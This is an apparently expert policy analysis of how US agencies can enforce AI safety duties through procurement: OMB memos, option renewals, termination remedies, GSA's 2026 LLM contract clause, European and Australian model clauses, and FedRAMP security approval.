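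The memo requires contracts to include terms on testing and monitoring, among other subjects, but it contains no procedure for adding them to existing contracts. The agency has to negotiate a modification, and the vendor can refuse without breaking any rule because OMB's instructions bind only the agency. If the vendor refuses, the agency must give up the service or extend a contract that does not meet OMB's requirements.

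Other parts of M-25-22 make it easier for an agency to stop using a vendor's service. Vought tells agencies to set criteria, where practicable, for when to stop using an AI system, and lists changes in cost, agency needs, vendor-proposed requirements and model performance as possible signals. An agency could also include a vendor's refusal to admit auditors. Once the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the vendor on access to its data, the data's format and any transfer. A vendor that sees these preparations well before the option date has more reason to believe the agency might leave.

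The second memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is more explicit about timing. It requires contracts for large language models (LLMs) to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies "should, to the extent practicable," modify existing LLM contracts to include the requirements, and should do so before exercising any option that extends the contract. An agency could add an audit or a reporting duty in the same way, although the memo's two principles are not mainly duties to prevent harm.

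This puts the steps in the right order, but if a vendor refuses a modification, the officer could conclude that it was not "practicable" and exercise the option anyway. M-26-04 does not require the agency to publish that decision or report how many contracts it has changed. For new solicitations, by contrast, agencies must include the terms.

M-26-04 also advises agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" under the contract. If a vendor breaches one and refuses to correct the failure, the agency can then terminate for default more easily, because the vendor has already agreed that the requirement is important. A contract could also identify an audit right or a 72-hour incident report as material. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, so an agency with options running to 2029 cannot count on it for the whole contract.

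### The telecom ban

Congress has gone further for some Chinese telecommunications equipment. Under Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, agencies may not buy covered equipment or "extend or renew" contracts for it. With some exceptions, they also may not make, extend or renew a contract with a company that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. A company can therefore lose a government contract because of equipment it uses for its other customers.

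An overlapping rule covers nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. The Department of War (Department of Defense) implements it, together with part of Section 889, through *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which lists exercising an option among the forbidden extensions. The Secretary may waive the rule case by case, for a single one-year period, but must certify to Congress that safeguards are in place and that the department is removing the equipment.

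Under the ban, the officer no longer weighs the loss from keeping the vendor against the cost of replacing it. So q from the earlier inequality, the chance that the buyer refuses to renew after finding a breach, is close to 1. Neither OMB memo raises q that far, because an agency can still decide that it needs the service too much to insist.

The ban is weaker at detecting breaches. An officer may accept a vendor's statement that it does not supply the covered equipment unless the officer has an independent reason to doubt it. The ban also concerns a fairly definite fact, whether a system contains equipment from particular companies. It is much harder to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer has tested a model adequately. Congress could more easily make renewal depend on a completed audit or a filed incident report than on a finding that the model is safe.

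### Enforcing a duty during the term

An agency can act before the option date if a vendor breaks a duty already in its contract. Its first formal step is usually a cure notice, a written warning that identifies the failure and gives the vendor time to correct it. Under non-commercial contracts, *Subpart 49.4* of the published FAR requires at least 10 days for most failures other than late delivery.

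Commercial contracts follow Part 12 instead. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) pointed out that Part 12 required officers to send a cure notice before ending a commercial contract for anything other than late delivery, but the standard clause that the vendor signs did not mention one. Vendors and officials can avoid a dispute over this by writing the notice and its deadline into the safety duty. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 12 Crosswalk* shows that the overhaul moved the commercial termination rules to section 12.304.

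The officer can also refuse to accept services that fall short of the contract, and can then demand correction or a lower price. This is simple when the vendor must deliver something for each payment, such as a quarterly report from an independent auditor. It is harder when the chatbot works well but the vendor has not reported an incident, because the agency has been using the service it paid for. If the agency paid for the whole year in advance, it has no payment left to withhold. An agency that wants this remedy should give the safety duty a separate price, payable on completion.

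#### Ending the contract

Termination for cause is the most severe remedy a contracting officer can use alone. The standard commercial clause allows it if a vendor fails to comply with the contract's terms or to give adequate assurance that it will perform. The government then owes nothing for services it has not accepted, and it can claim damages. For non-commercial contracts, SamSearch's *49.402 Termination of Fixed-Price Contracts for Default* summarises the vendor's liability as the extra cost of buying the service elsewhere, plus other damages.

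The officer needs evidence to terminate for cause. SamSearch's *FAR 12.403—Termination* describes a policy that the officer consult government lawyers first and a duty to report the termination. The vendor might argue that a missed audit was minor or that the agency let an earlier breach pass. If a court finds the termination improper, the commercial clause converts it into a termination for convenience, and the agency pays what it would have paid to end the contract without alleging fault.

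An officer may terminate all or part of a contract for convenience when doing so is in the government's interest, and courts presume that the officer acted in good faith. Under a commercial contract, the vendor then receives the share of the price that matches the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. These payment terms give the government no right to audit the vendor's records, so an agency cannot end the contract and then use the settlement to investigate the vendor's safety practices.

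This power lets the agency ask for a new duty mid-term and threaten to terminate if the vendor refuses. A termination may be hard to reverse, though. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 49, which covers non-commercial terminations and serves as guidance for commercial ones, the agency can reinstate terminated work only with the vendor's written consent. The vendor could ask for better terms before consenting.

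Settling the bill can take much longer than ending the service. Commercial vendors have typically tried to submit their claims within the year that FAR Part 49 allows, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). The proposed 90-day deadline would not bind commercial contracts directly, but it might influence their timetable.

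#### Ratings and exclusion

Agencies normally rate contractors' performance on larger contracts once a year in a shared government database. The vendor can comment on its rating and ask a more senior official to review a disagreement. A poor rating may count against the vendor when other agencies choose between offers. The rating categories include quality, schedule and management, but none is specifically for AI safety, so an official would have to explain why a missed incident report belongs under one of them.

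Ratings are easier to use than termination because the agency keeps its service. The agency can also use them to warn a vendor before the option date. Their effect depends on how many other customers read them and have a choice of suppliers, and it is doubtful that an agency already dependent on one developer has that choice.

Suspension and debarment exclude a company from new awards across the executive branch. A specialised agency official decides, though a contracting officer can refer a case. Suspension is temporary, usually while an investigation or legal case continues, and debarment generally lasts up to three years. The grounds include fraud and serious breaches of contract, such as a wilful failure to perform, but not refusing to accept a new safety duty. The official may exclude a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

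Existing contracts can continue while a vendor is excluded, but the Part 17 text bars contracting officers from exercising options on them during that time. An exclusion would therefore put all of a frontier developer's federal renewals at risk at once. It would also deprive every agency of the model, which makes the remedy hard to use for anything short of serious misconduct. A vendor that falsely states it has met its duties can be separately liable under the False Claims Act.

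### Who can enforce the duty

These powers belong to the government as a party to the contract. A person harmed by a misused model usually cannot enforce an audit clause, even if the clause was meant to protect people like them. *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) concerned agreements in which drug makers promised the government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. The county, which ran some of those clinics, sued as a beneficiary and lost. The Supreme Court held that the agreements only implemented a statute, and that Congress had given the clinics no right to sue under it.

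An AI contract could expressly give outsiders rights, but vendors would resist that and agencies have little reason to ask for it. A victim may still be able to sue the developer under ordinary injury law. But it is up to an agency officer to enforce the contract itself, and when a breached duty mainly protects the public, the agency may have suffered no loss.

If an agency bought Claude through a reseller, it sends its cure notice to the reseller, and a termination ends the reseller's contract. Poor ratings also go to the reseller unless the developer holds its own government contract. Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to provide information or change the product. The developer similarly depends on the reseller when the contract ends, because under the Part 49 text subcontractors have no direct contractual rights against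 the government and must bring any claim to the company that hired them.

Rival vendors can protest a new award, or a modification so large that the buyer should have opened it to competition, but they cannot ask a court to enforce the incumbent's safety duties.

### How disputes run

The Contract Disputes Act governs disputes under ordinary federal contracts, including commercial ones. A vendor that thinks an audit demand exceeds what the contract allows sends a written claim to the contracting officer, and must certify the claim if it is for more than $100,000. The officer normally has 60 days to decide or, for a claim above that amount, to set a date for deciding. A vendor that disagrees with the decision has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

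The standard commercial clause requires the vendor to keep performing during a dispute, so a developer normally cannot switch off an agency's model over a disagreement about an audit. But the service may continue without the audit until the dispute is resolved. A two-year dispute can outlast the remaining option periods, so an agency with a good legal case may still get a faster result by declining to renew.

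Other transaction agreements have no standard procedure, so the parties write their own rules on notice, correction, termination and appeal. The Contract Disputes Act generally does not cover these agreements. A typical agreement might send a dispute first to the two project managers and then to a senior official. Whether a court can hear the case afterwards depends on the claim and the agreement's wording.

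An agency might negotiate a right to suspend payment as soon as the vendor refuses an auditor access, and a vendor might negotiate a right to end the contract. OpenAI said that it could end its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon if the government violated the terms. Washington Technology notes that the scope of any such right depends on provisions that OpenAI has not disclosed. A right to leave during a dispute gives a developer leverage that it would mostly lack under an ordinary contract.

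### A one-year contract with two options

Suppose an agency signs a commercial contract for a frontier model on 1 October 2026, with a one-year base period and two one-year options. The contract includes clause 52.217-8 but does not require the vendor to undergo audits. The agency now wants a yearly inspection by an independent auditor.

| Date | What the agency can do | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
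| Before award | Put the audit in the solicitation | Choose another bidder |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Propose a bilateral modification | Continue unchanged, or terminate for convenience |
| April to July 2027 | Negotiate, and test a rival model | Start preparing a new competition |
| By 1 August 2027 | Send preliminary notice of the first option | Continue negotiating; the notice does not commit the agency |
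| By 30 September 2027 | Sign the modification, then exercise the option | Extend on the old terms, extend for up to six months, or leave |
| By 30 September 2028 | Try again before the second option | Face the same choices, probably with a higher switching cost |
| By 30 September 2029 | Put the audit in a new contract | Choose another vendor, or negotiate a bridge |

Once the contract is signed, the agency's best chance to add safety terms is between April and September 2027. If the vendor refuses to sign them in July, the agency can still run a competition and use the six-month extension to keep the service until 31 March 2028. If it takes this extension instead of the full year, it will usually lose both option years and their agreed prices, so it needs to be fairly sure that it can move to another vendor.

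If the agency exercises the first option on the old terms, the vendor learns that it could refuse new ones without losing the contract. The agency can ask for them again in 2028, but M-26-04 will have expired by then unless OMB extends it. The memo gives officials a reason to reopen the contract before an option, which may make the conversation easier for some of them, though it does not require a general safety audit.

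Now suppose the vendor signs the modification in July 2027 and the agency exercises the option. The audit duty carries into the second option year automatically. In February 2028 the vendor turns the auditor away. This time it has broken the contract, so the officer can send a cure notice. If the vendor still refuses after the notice's deadline, the officer can terminate for cause, and the vendor can appeal.

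The officer may prefer to keep the service running, record the refusal in the vendor's rating and decline the second option in September. That would give the agency about seven months to find a replacement, but it would be using an unaudited model during that time.

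## Safety duties in US civilian AI contracts

The agency in that example had to negotiate its audit alone. Since 19 October 2026, GSA's contracting officers have had to include a standard clause (552.239-7001) in new contracts for services built on large language models (LLMs). It lets the government run its own safety tests on the model its staff use and stop using that model at any time. The vendor must also report certain violations and any change that weakens the model's safeguards. The clause gives the government much less power to inspect the developer's own practices.

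GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, FedScoop, 2026), that makes it GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into its regulations through formal rulemaking.

### The companies the clause reaches

GSA's AI contract clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office tools in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the model. It therefore applies to some office software that M-25-22, the White House memo on buying AI, may exempt as a common commercial product. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause does not apply if the contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems.

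Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, issued the deviation for GSA's own contracting staff, not for the whole government. Other agencies come under it when they order from a GSA contract that contains it. A department that signs its own contract or an other transaction agreement has to write its own terms.

A contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. But Wiley reports that the final text defines a subcontractor as a firm that itself processes, transmits or handles that data. When an agency uses a frontier model on a cloud company's servers, the model's developer may never see the agency's prompts, so it might not count as a subcontractor even though it trained the model and decided how to test it.

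Two parts of the industry had each asked GSA to place the burden on the other. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the clause limited to LLM developers, because companies that build services on someone else's model would probably be unable to comply. GSA moved towards Nvidia's position. That position suits a duty to protect an agency's files, since whoever holds the files can protect them, but it is much less suited to a duty to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, because the developer knows most about that.

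A contractor may have no agreement with the developer of an open model to which a duty could be added, because anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for these developers (PSC 2026). GSA responded with a partial exception. Contractors need not pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to makers of fully open models, who also publish their code and training data, but the exception does not cover developers who publish only the weights.

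The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. It can demonstrate compliance by producing flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and a record of its own checks. An attestation is a company's statement about itself, so this evidence is close to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. A reseller that has collected signed terms and attestations may have met its duty without learning anything about how the developer works.

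### Two deadlines for telling the government

The contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. A leak of an agency's prompts would probably qualify, because most of the clause concerns government data. The 72-hour deadline would not apply if another customer used the same model to write malware, because the contractor would not have violated the clause.

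The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, included a broader duty. It required the contractor to report "any confirmed or suspected incident", as defined in federal information security law, within 72 hours. The contractor then had to send daily updates until it resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days if government data was involved. The legal definition includes an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The theft of a model would fit that definition, and the reporting duty was not expressly limited to government data, so an agency could have argued that the vendor had to report the theft even if no agency file was affected.

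Even that wording was about security. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could plan a cyberattack, or had deceived its testers, could reasonably have decided that there was no incident to report, because nobody had broken into anything. In June, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, still listed "robust incident reporting" among the revised draft's main duties. In the October clause, a violation rather than an incident triggers the 72-hour notice.

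The other deadline, seven calendar days, applies when the contractor identifies a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, materially increases bias in its outputs, or makes them less truthful or useful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on what private buyers could copy from the clause.

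This term comes closest of any in the clause to protecting the public, because a developer that loosens a guardrail often does so for every customer. But the notice can come weeks after the change. Suppose a developer relaxes its cyberattack filter on 1 March and finds on 20 March that the model now helps with more attacks. If the contractor learns of this the same day, it has until 27 March to tell the agency. By then, agency staff will have been using the changed model for 26 days.

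The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the problem, so a careful vendor will send more notices than a careless one, and a vendor that never tests its changes may never have anything to report. A reseller may also learn about a change only when the developer announces it. The notice duty works best if the government also runs its own tests, because it can then ask why a vendor missed a change that those tests detected.

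Even if a vendor notified an agency promptly, the agency might not be able to share the notice. Under the March draft, the government could not disclose a contractor's confidential documentation and information unless the law specifically required it. A contracting officer who learned of a weakened guardrail would have had trouble warning a hospital that used the same model.

### The government's own tests

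Will reports that the government may run automated tests of the LLM for safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else it chooses. It can run its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) on the production system as the contractor has configured it for government users. This matters because a vendor's demonstration may use a different version or settings. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests.

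Under the March draft, the benchmarks, test data and methods belonged to the government, which did not have to show them to the vendor. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, asked GSA to describe in general terms, at the time of contract, the benchmarks it would use to judge ideological bias. That would be fair to vendors and need not spoil the tests if the government kept the questions secret.

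An automated benchmark can show how often a model refuses dangerous requests and whether an update changed that rate, but not who can copy the model, whether the developer ignored a bad test result, or what the developer's unreleased models can do. The results also may not apply to other customers, because an assistant configured for a benefits office may refuse far more requests than the same model sold directly to programmers.

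The clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, so a contractor should not be able to block a government safety test by citing its usage policy. A developer that is not a party to the contract might still enforce its own policy, and an automatic filter could suspend the testers' account before anyone had looked at the clause. Agencies would be wise to arrange the tests with the developer in advance.

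Agencies also need their own safety tests, because an evaluation window is of little use without them, as Zava points out. Few small agencies will have built a set of tests for a frontier model, so the right to evaluate one will be more useful if one part of government writes tests that the others can use.

#### Access before a replacement

Before withdrawing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new versions side by side. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a third party controls the withdrawal, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days of receiving the third party's notice and use best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

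A large developer should not find the longer period hard to meet. Zava points out that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude on 30 November 2026, and recommended a replacement. An agency buying through a reseller could have had most of that time to switch, if the reseller passed the notice on promptly and the replacement was approved for government use.

The agency can evaluate a new model before switching to it. If the model is worse at sorting disability claims, for example, the agency can refuse to use it for that. But the developer may have released the model to the public weeks earlier, in which case a government test that finds a dangerous capability comes too late to affect the release.

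#### Documents and logs

According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request. The March list also included known limitations, system cards (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) and any other information the government needed to monitor the system's risks. But it covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never studied a risk had nothing to hand over about it.

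The contractor must also summarize the steps the system takes between a prompt and an answer, such as which model handled the request and which sources it retrieved. This applies only to steps that the system performs and records. According to the text, the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning. The summary, called an audit trail, can help an agency reconstruct what an AI agent did with the agency's files after something goes wrong, but it would not help anyone audit the vendor.

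### Suspending use and paying for the exit

An agency that dislikes a test result can suspend use of the LLM at any time. It does not have to find a breach first, so it can act on worrying evidence that would not support a termination for cause. Suspension puts more pressure on a vendor that charges by use than on one that has already been paid for the year. The right to suspend use does not by itself include a right to a refund, so an agency that wants a refund right should write it into the order.

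The same power can serve purposes unrelated to safety. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she could not define that phrase exactly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought the final clause was better than the drafts but said it still left officials some room to pressure vendors. A vendor that expects politics to decide whether it keeps its contract has less reason to spend money on safety, because good results may not protect it.

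If the government terminates for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system, but only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency spent $3 million removing a system it had bought on a $2 million order, it could recover at most $500,000 and would have to pay the other $2.5 million itself. The payment therefore reduces the buyer's switching cost, S in the earlier comparison, by at most a quarter of the order's price, which would be almost nothing on a heavily discounted order.

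The payment follows a termination for cause, so an agency that lets an option lapse cannot count on it, and the cap matters less to the renewal threat than it may appear. A data-export duty in the March draft could have strengthened that threat more, because an agency that can take its records with it depends less on the vendor at every option date. The draft would have required contractors to provide tools for exporting government data, including past conversations and custom knowledge bases, in open formats that another system could read.

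### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published the March draft on the 6th with two weeks for comments, and first planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in the next update, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed that step and extended the comment period to 3 April after industry objected. GSA released a revised draft on 17 June, with comments due by 3 August, and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

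| Term | March draft | October clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies behind the service | Contractor is responsible for their compliance | Best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors that handle government data | Weaker |
| Tools for government tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts | Weaker |
| Summary of the system's steps | Required wherever the system uses such steps | Required so far as the system records them | Weaker |
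| Access before a replacement | Reasonable efforts, 30 or 15 days | The same, with an easier rule where a third party controls the model | Weaker for resold models |
| Notice of weakened guardrails | Seven days after identifying the change | Seven days after identifying a material change | Nearly the same |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time | Stronger |
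| Decommissioning costs | No cap | 25% of the affected order | Weaker |
| Ideological neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow two principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Most of it removed |

Although GSA weakened some duties between drafts, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* found the June text stricter on ideology, because it required contractors to ensure neutrality and the March text had required only commercial efforts. The June text also included a separate flow-down clause for each kind of company in the supply chain. GSA dropped those categories in October, which simplified the text but created the doubt about developers that never handle government data.

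The licence to use the model also changed. The March draft let the government use the model for any lawful purpose and barred it from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, the draft required vendors to report weakened guardrails but stopped them from applying some of their guardrails to the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes a June licence limited to the purposes set out in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. The June terms were better for vendors and for agencies that wanted to keep the vendor's safeguards in place.

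GSA said it was using the comments to reduce duplicated work and make the clause more practical for commercial companies. Some changes closely match particular comments, including Nvidia's on data and one from Tillipman on information that reveals how the government works. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Much of the industry's objection concerned open-source AI and ideological neutrality. All three versions kept the government's right to test for safety and the seven-day notice. The comments did more to weaken the terms that would make a contractor responsible for the developer that supplies its model, which are the terms a buyer of a resold frontier model most needs.

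### Getting the clause into contracts already signed

Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA's rules add the words "with appropriate consideration" (Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Consideration is the legal term for something of value given in return. An officer might offer more money or, at the option date, another year of work.

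A GSA schedule contract has a five-year base period and three five-year options, so waiting for an option date could delay a new safety duty for years. GSA can act sooner through a mass modification, in which it offers the same change to every schedule contractor and each decides whether to sign. The law firm Bradley (2026) told clients in the spring that they would have 60 days to accept and should raise any objections before accepting.

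GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule on 6 November 2026 through an update called Refresh 34, but it is unclear whether the update included it. Even if it did, a change to the schedule contract generally does not alter existing orders. To get the clause, an agency that ordered a year of Claude in September would need to have that order modified or wait until it placed a new one. For most agencies, the date of the next order therefore matters more than the date of the update, and the next order usually comes within a year.

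Vendors may still bargain over the terms of an order. Under the March draft, the parties could revise the terms on replacing models and on notice of weakened guardrails, but not those on incident reports and government testing. An agency in a hurry could have given up the seven-day notice, while one with more time could have asked for 60 days with each new model.

### What the two White House memos add

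M-25-22, at least as written, goes further on testing than the GSA clause. Its terms provide for regular evaluation, with test data hidden from the vendor where practicable, and require the vendor to allow the access and time the tests need. Hiding the data matters because a vendor that knows the questions can tune a model to answer them.

M-25-22 does not supply a clause, however, so each agency has to write its own. An agency might specify a quarterly test, with 10 working days of access and a named tester. If it instead copies the memo's general wording, the vendor might treat a login to the public product as sufficient access. GSA's clause is less demanding but already written, which matters a lot to an office with no AI specialist. An agency ordering from GSA could use that clause for the right to test and M-25-22 for the timetable.

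M-26-04, the memo on ideological neutrality, is mostly about disclosure. For each LLM, agencies should at least obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model, what controls the company applies and what changes other companies have made. The memo discourages demands for model weights. Large developers usually publish system cards with the results of some dangerous-capability tests, so agencies will receive some information relevant to public safety, but most of it is already public.

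The memo also advises describing the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This may help the government under the False Claims Act, which can make a company pay triple damages for knowingly false claims. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that such a label does not settle whether a requirement is material. If the government pays a bill in full despite knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

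The ruling gives an agency a legal reason to address breaches before it renews a contract. Suppose a contract makes reporting incidents within 72 hours a condition of payment, and the agency discovers that the vendor concealed one. If the agency extends the contract without comment and keeps paying, it weakens any later case over that breach or a similar one. It should at least object in writing and obtain a correction before signing the extension.

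### How the US terms score

| Source of the duty | Audits | Incident reporting | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Weak: documents and subcontractors' attestations | Partial: violations within 72 hours, weakened guardrails within seven days | Good for the model in service, limited for its replacement |
| M-25-22 | Weak: evaluates the system, not the company | Weak: relies on the agency's monitoring | Good if the agency writes the details into the contract |
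| M-26-04 | Weak: vendor's own disclosures | Weak: a channel for users' complaints | Weak: results of the vendor's own tests |

Evaluation access scores best because it requires the least from the developer. The government tests a product it already uses, and the company does not have to open its offices or files. The agency also benefits directly because the same tests show whether the service works.

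Brundage and colleagues propose letting an outside auditor examine the whole company, but no duty in the table allows this. The March draft contained no such term, and neither Will nor Zava describes one in the October clause. GSA has not asked for such an audit, though it buys for the whole government and so has a much better case for one than an office buying a few chatbot subscriptions.

The clause also does not require testing before release. A government tester who finds a serious problem in a successor model can keep it out of one agency but cannot delay its launch. Neither deadline in the clause clearly requires a report when another customer is harmed. The seven-day notice may reveal a weakness that affects everyone, but a developer that learned criminals had used its model in a string of attacks could have nothing to report under that term if it had not changed the model.

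An agency can ask for any of these duties separately, in a solicitation or before it places an order, but it would again be negotiating alone.

### The European and Australian model clauses

European public buyers have written contract clauses that include some of the missing duties. In March 2025, a group of these buyers, supported by the European Commission, updated the EU's model contractual AI clauses. The fuller version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used to decide who receives public benefits. It turns many of the Act's requirements into duties owed to the buyer, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, and lets the buyer audit compliance. A lighter version is for other systems, which would include many office chatbots.

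The audit right is stronger than anything in the GSA clause, but it binds only the supplier that signs the contract, and that supplier may not have developed the model.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers two sets of AI contract clauses. One is for sellers that use AI while doing other work for an agency, and deals mainly with disclosure, approval and records. The other is for agencies buying an AI system, and covers matters such as testing and human oversight. Buyers choose the clauses that fit the purchase.

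The European and Australian clauses are optional, so a buyer with little bargaining power can drop the audit right as soon as a frontier developer objects. GSA's officers, by contrast, must include their clause in new contracts. Even the European version covers only the system the buyer receives, so its audit right would not extend to a model the developer has built but not yet sold.

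## FedRAMP: security approval that must be kept

An agency that buys a frontier model usually reaches it through a cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of GSA, gives the government's standard security approval for cloud services and decides what vendors must prove to get it. FedRAMP can add conditions while contracts are running, without any vendor's signature, and can withdraw approval from a vendor that stops meeting them. It has enforced simple duties firmly. But it approved a Microsoft product largely because agencies were already using it, even though its reviewers had tried for years and failed to get the evidence they wanted from the company.

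### From application to approval

In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to prefer cloud services, and it created FedRAMP so that each agency would not have to vet the same service from scratch. Congress gave the programme a new legal basis at the end of 2022, as FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains.

Under the older process, known as Rev5, a vendor submits a security plan that describes how its service meets each required control, or safeguard, such as encrypting data sent between servers or limiting who can log in as an administrator. An independent firm then tests the controls and reports on them. FedRAMP accredits these firms, but the vendor hires and pays them, so a strict firm may lose a client.

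ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on privately any doubts they would not put in their reports. GSA replied that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for assessors who meet ethical and contractual expectations, and that assessors should state problems as formal findings.

An agency can also review a service against FedRAMP's standards and start using it before FedRAMP finishes its own review. Once FedRAMP approves the service, other agencies can rely on the same evidence, but each still decides whether the risk is acceptable for its own data. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information for that decision, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to examine the evidence closely, so they rely heavily on the approval.

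FedRAMP has officially called its approval a "certification" since May 2026 and sorts services into Classes A to D. Class C, the most common, is close to the old "moderate" level.

### What a vendor must do to keep it

Approved vendors have continuing duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes required quarterly reports. Vendors also need an independent assessment each year. From January 2027, it must cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). These indicators measure security outcomes, while the older process relied more on written descriptions.

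The rules on significant changes have become looser in one respect. Vendors used to request permission, but the 2026 FedRAMP rules require them to give notice instead, with requirements that vary by type of change. A vendor can therefore fix a weakness sooner, but the process is less helpful to an agency that wants to test a new model before its staff use it.

In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed new rules on security incidents. According to Mondaq's *Leveling Up*, a vendor would notify FedRAMP and its agency customers of an incident, and would also notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) if the incident affected the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*, FedRAMP would periodically check that vendors had working procedures, and a lack of reports could prompt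 a check. A vendor without proper procedures would get three months to correct the problem and could then lose its approval. Checking vendors that report no incidents would be a useful addition to GSA's AI clause.

A vendor that falls short must normally submit a corrective action plan with dates. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has flagged these plans on its public marketplace, where it also shows which services are "In Remediation" and keeps a log of events for each service. Any agency can see the warning before deciding on an option or a new order. The last step is revocation, which removes the approval for every agency at once.

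FedRAMP can also impose a new duty on services it has already approved. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered agencies to fix security flaws according to risk. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) moved the deadline for its own rules on finding and fixing flaws to 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. A vendor that misses the deadline can keep its approval under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the approval. An agency making the same change through its contracts would have needed each vendor's signature.

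FedRAMP sometimes gives vendors much less notice. On 23 April 2026 it published instructions for responding to an updated emergency directive on Cisco network equipment. It required vendors to submit a completed form by 29 April, six days later, and recommended that they list the types of system affected and summarise what they had done about them. Few audit clauses would let a buyer get answers from hundreds of vendors that quickly.

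### The faster process and the main AI products

FedRAMP's main weakness had been slow approval. According to FedRAMP (2025), final approvals were taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, at the start of fiscal year 2025, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a faster route, called 20x, based on the security indicators. After two pilot phases, it opened 20x to vendors generally in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

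GSA set up a FedRAMP priority scheme for generative AI in June 2024, described in *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), but FedRAMP withdrew it in January 2025 under an executive order. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced another scheme, for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to be in demand within government, be available on GSA's schedule and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months.

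FedRAMP gave priority vendors extra support and let them submit outside the standard window. The first service it listed was ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP described as guaranteeing data separation and protection. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the platform developers use to build on its models.

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the main AI products had reached different stages by early November 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, had the first Class C approval under the full 20x rules. ChatGPT had a Class C approval from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot approval at the lower Class B. Anthropic had products at the start of the process, though agencies can still use Claude through other companies' approved clouds.

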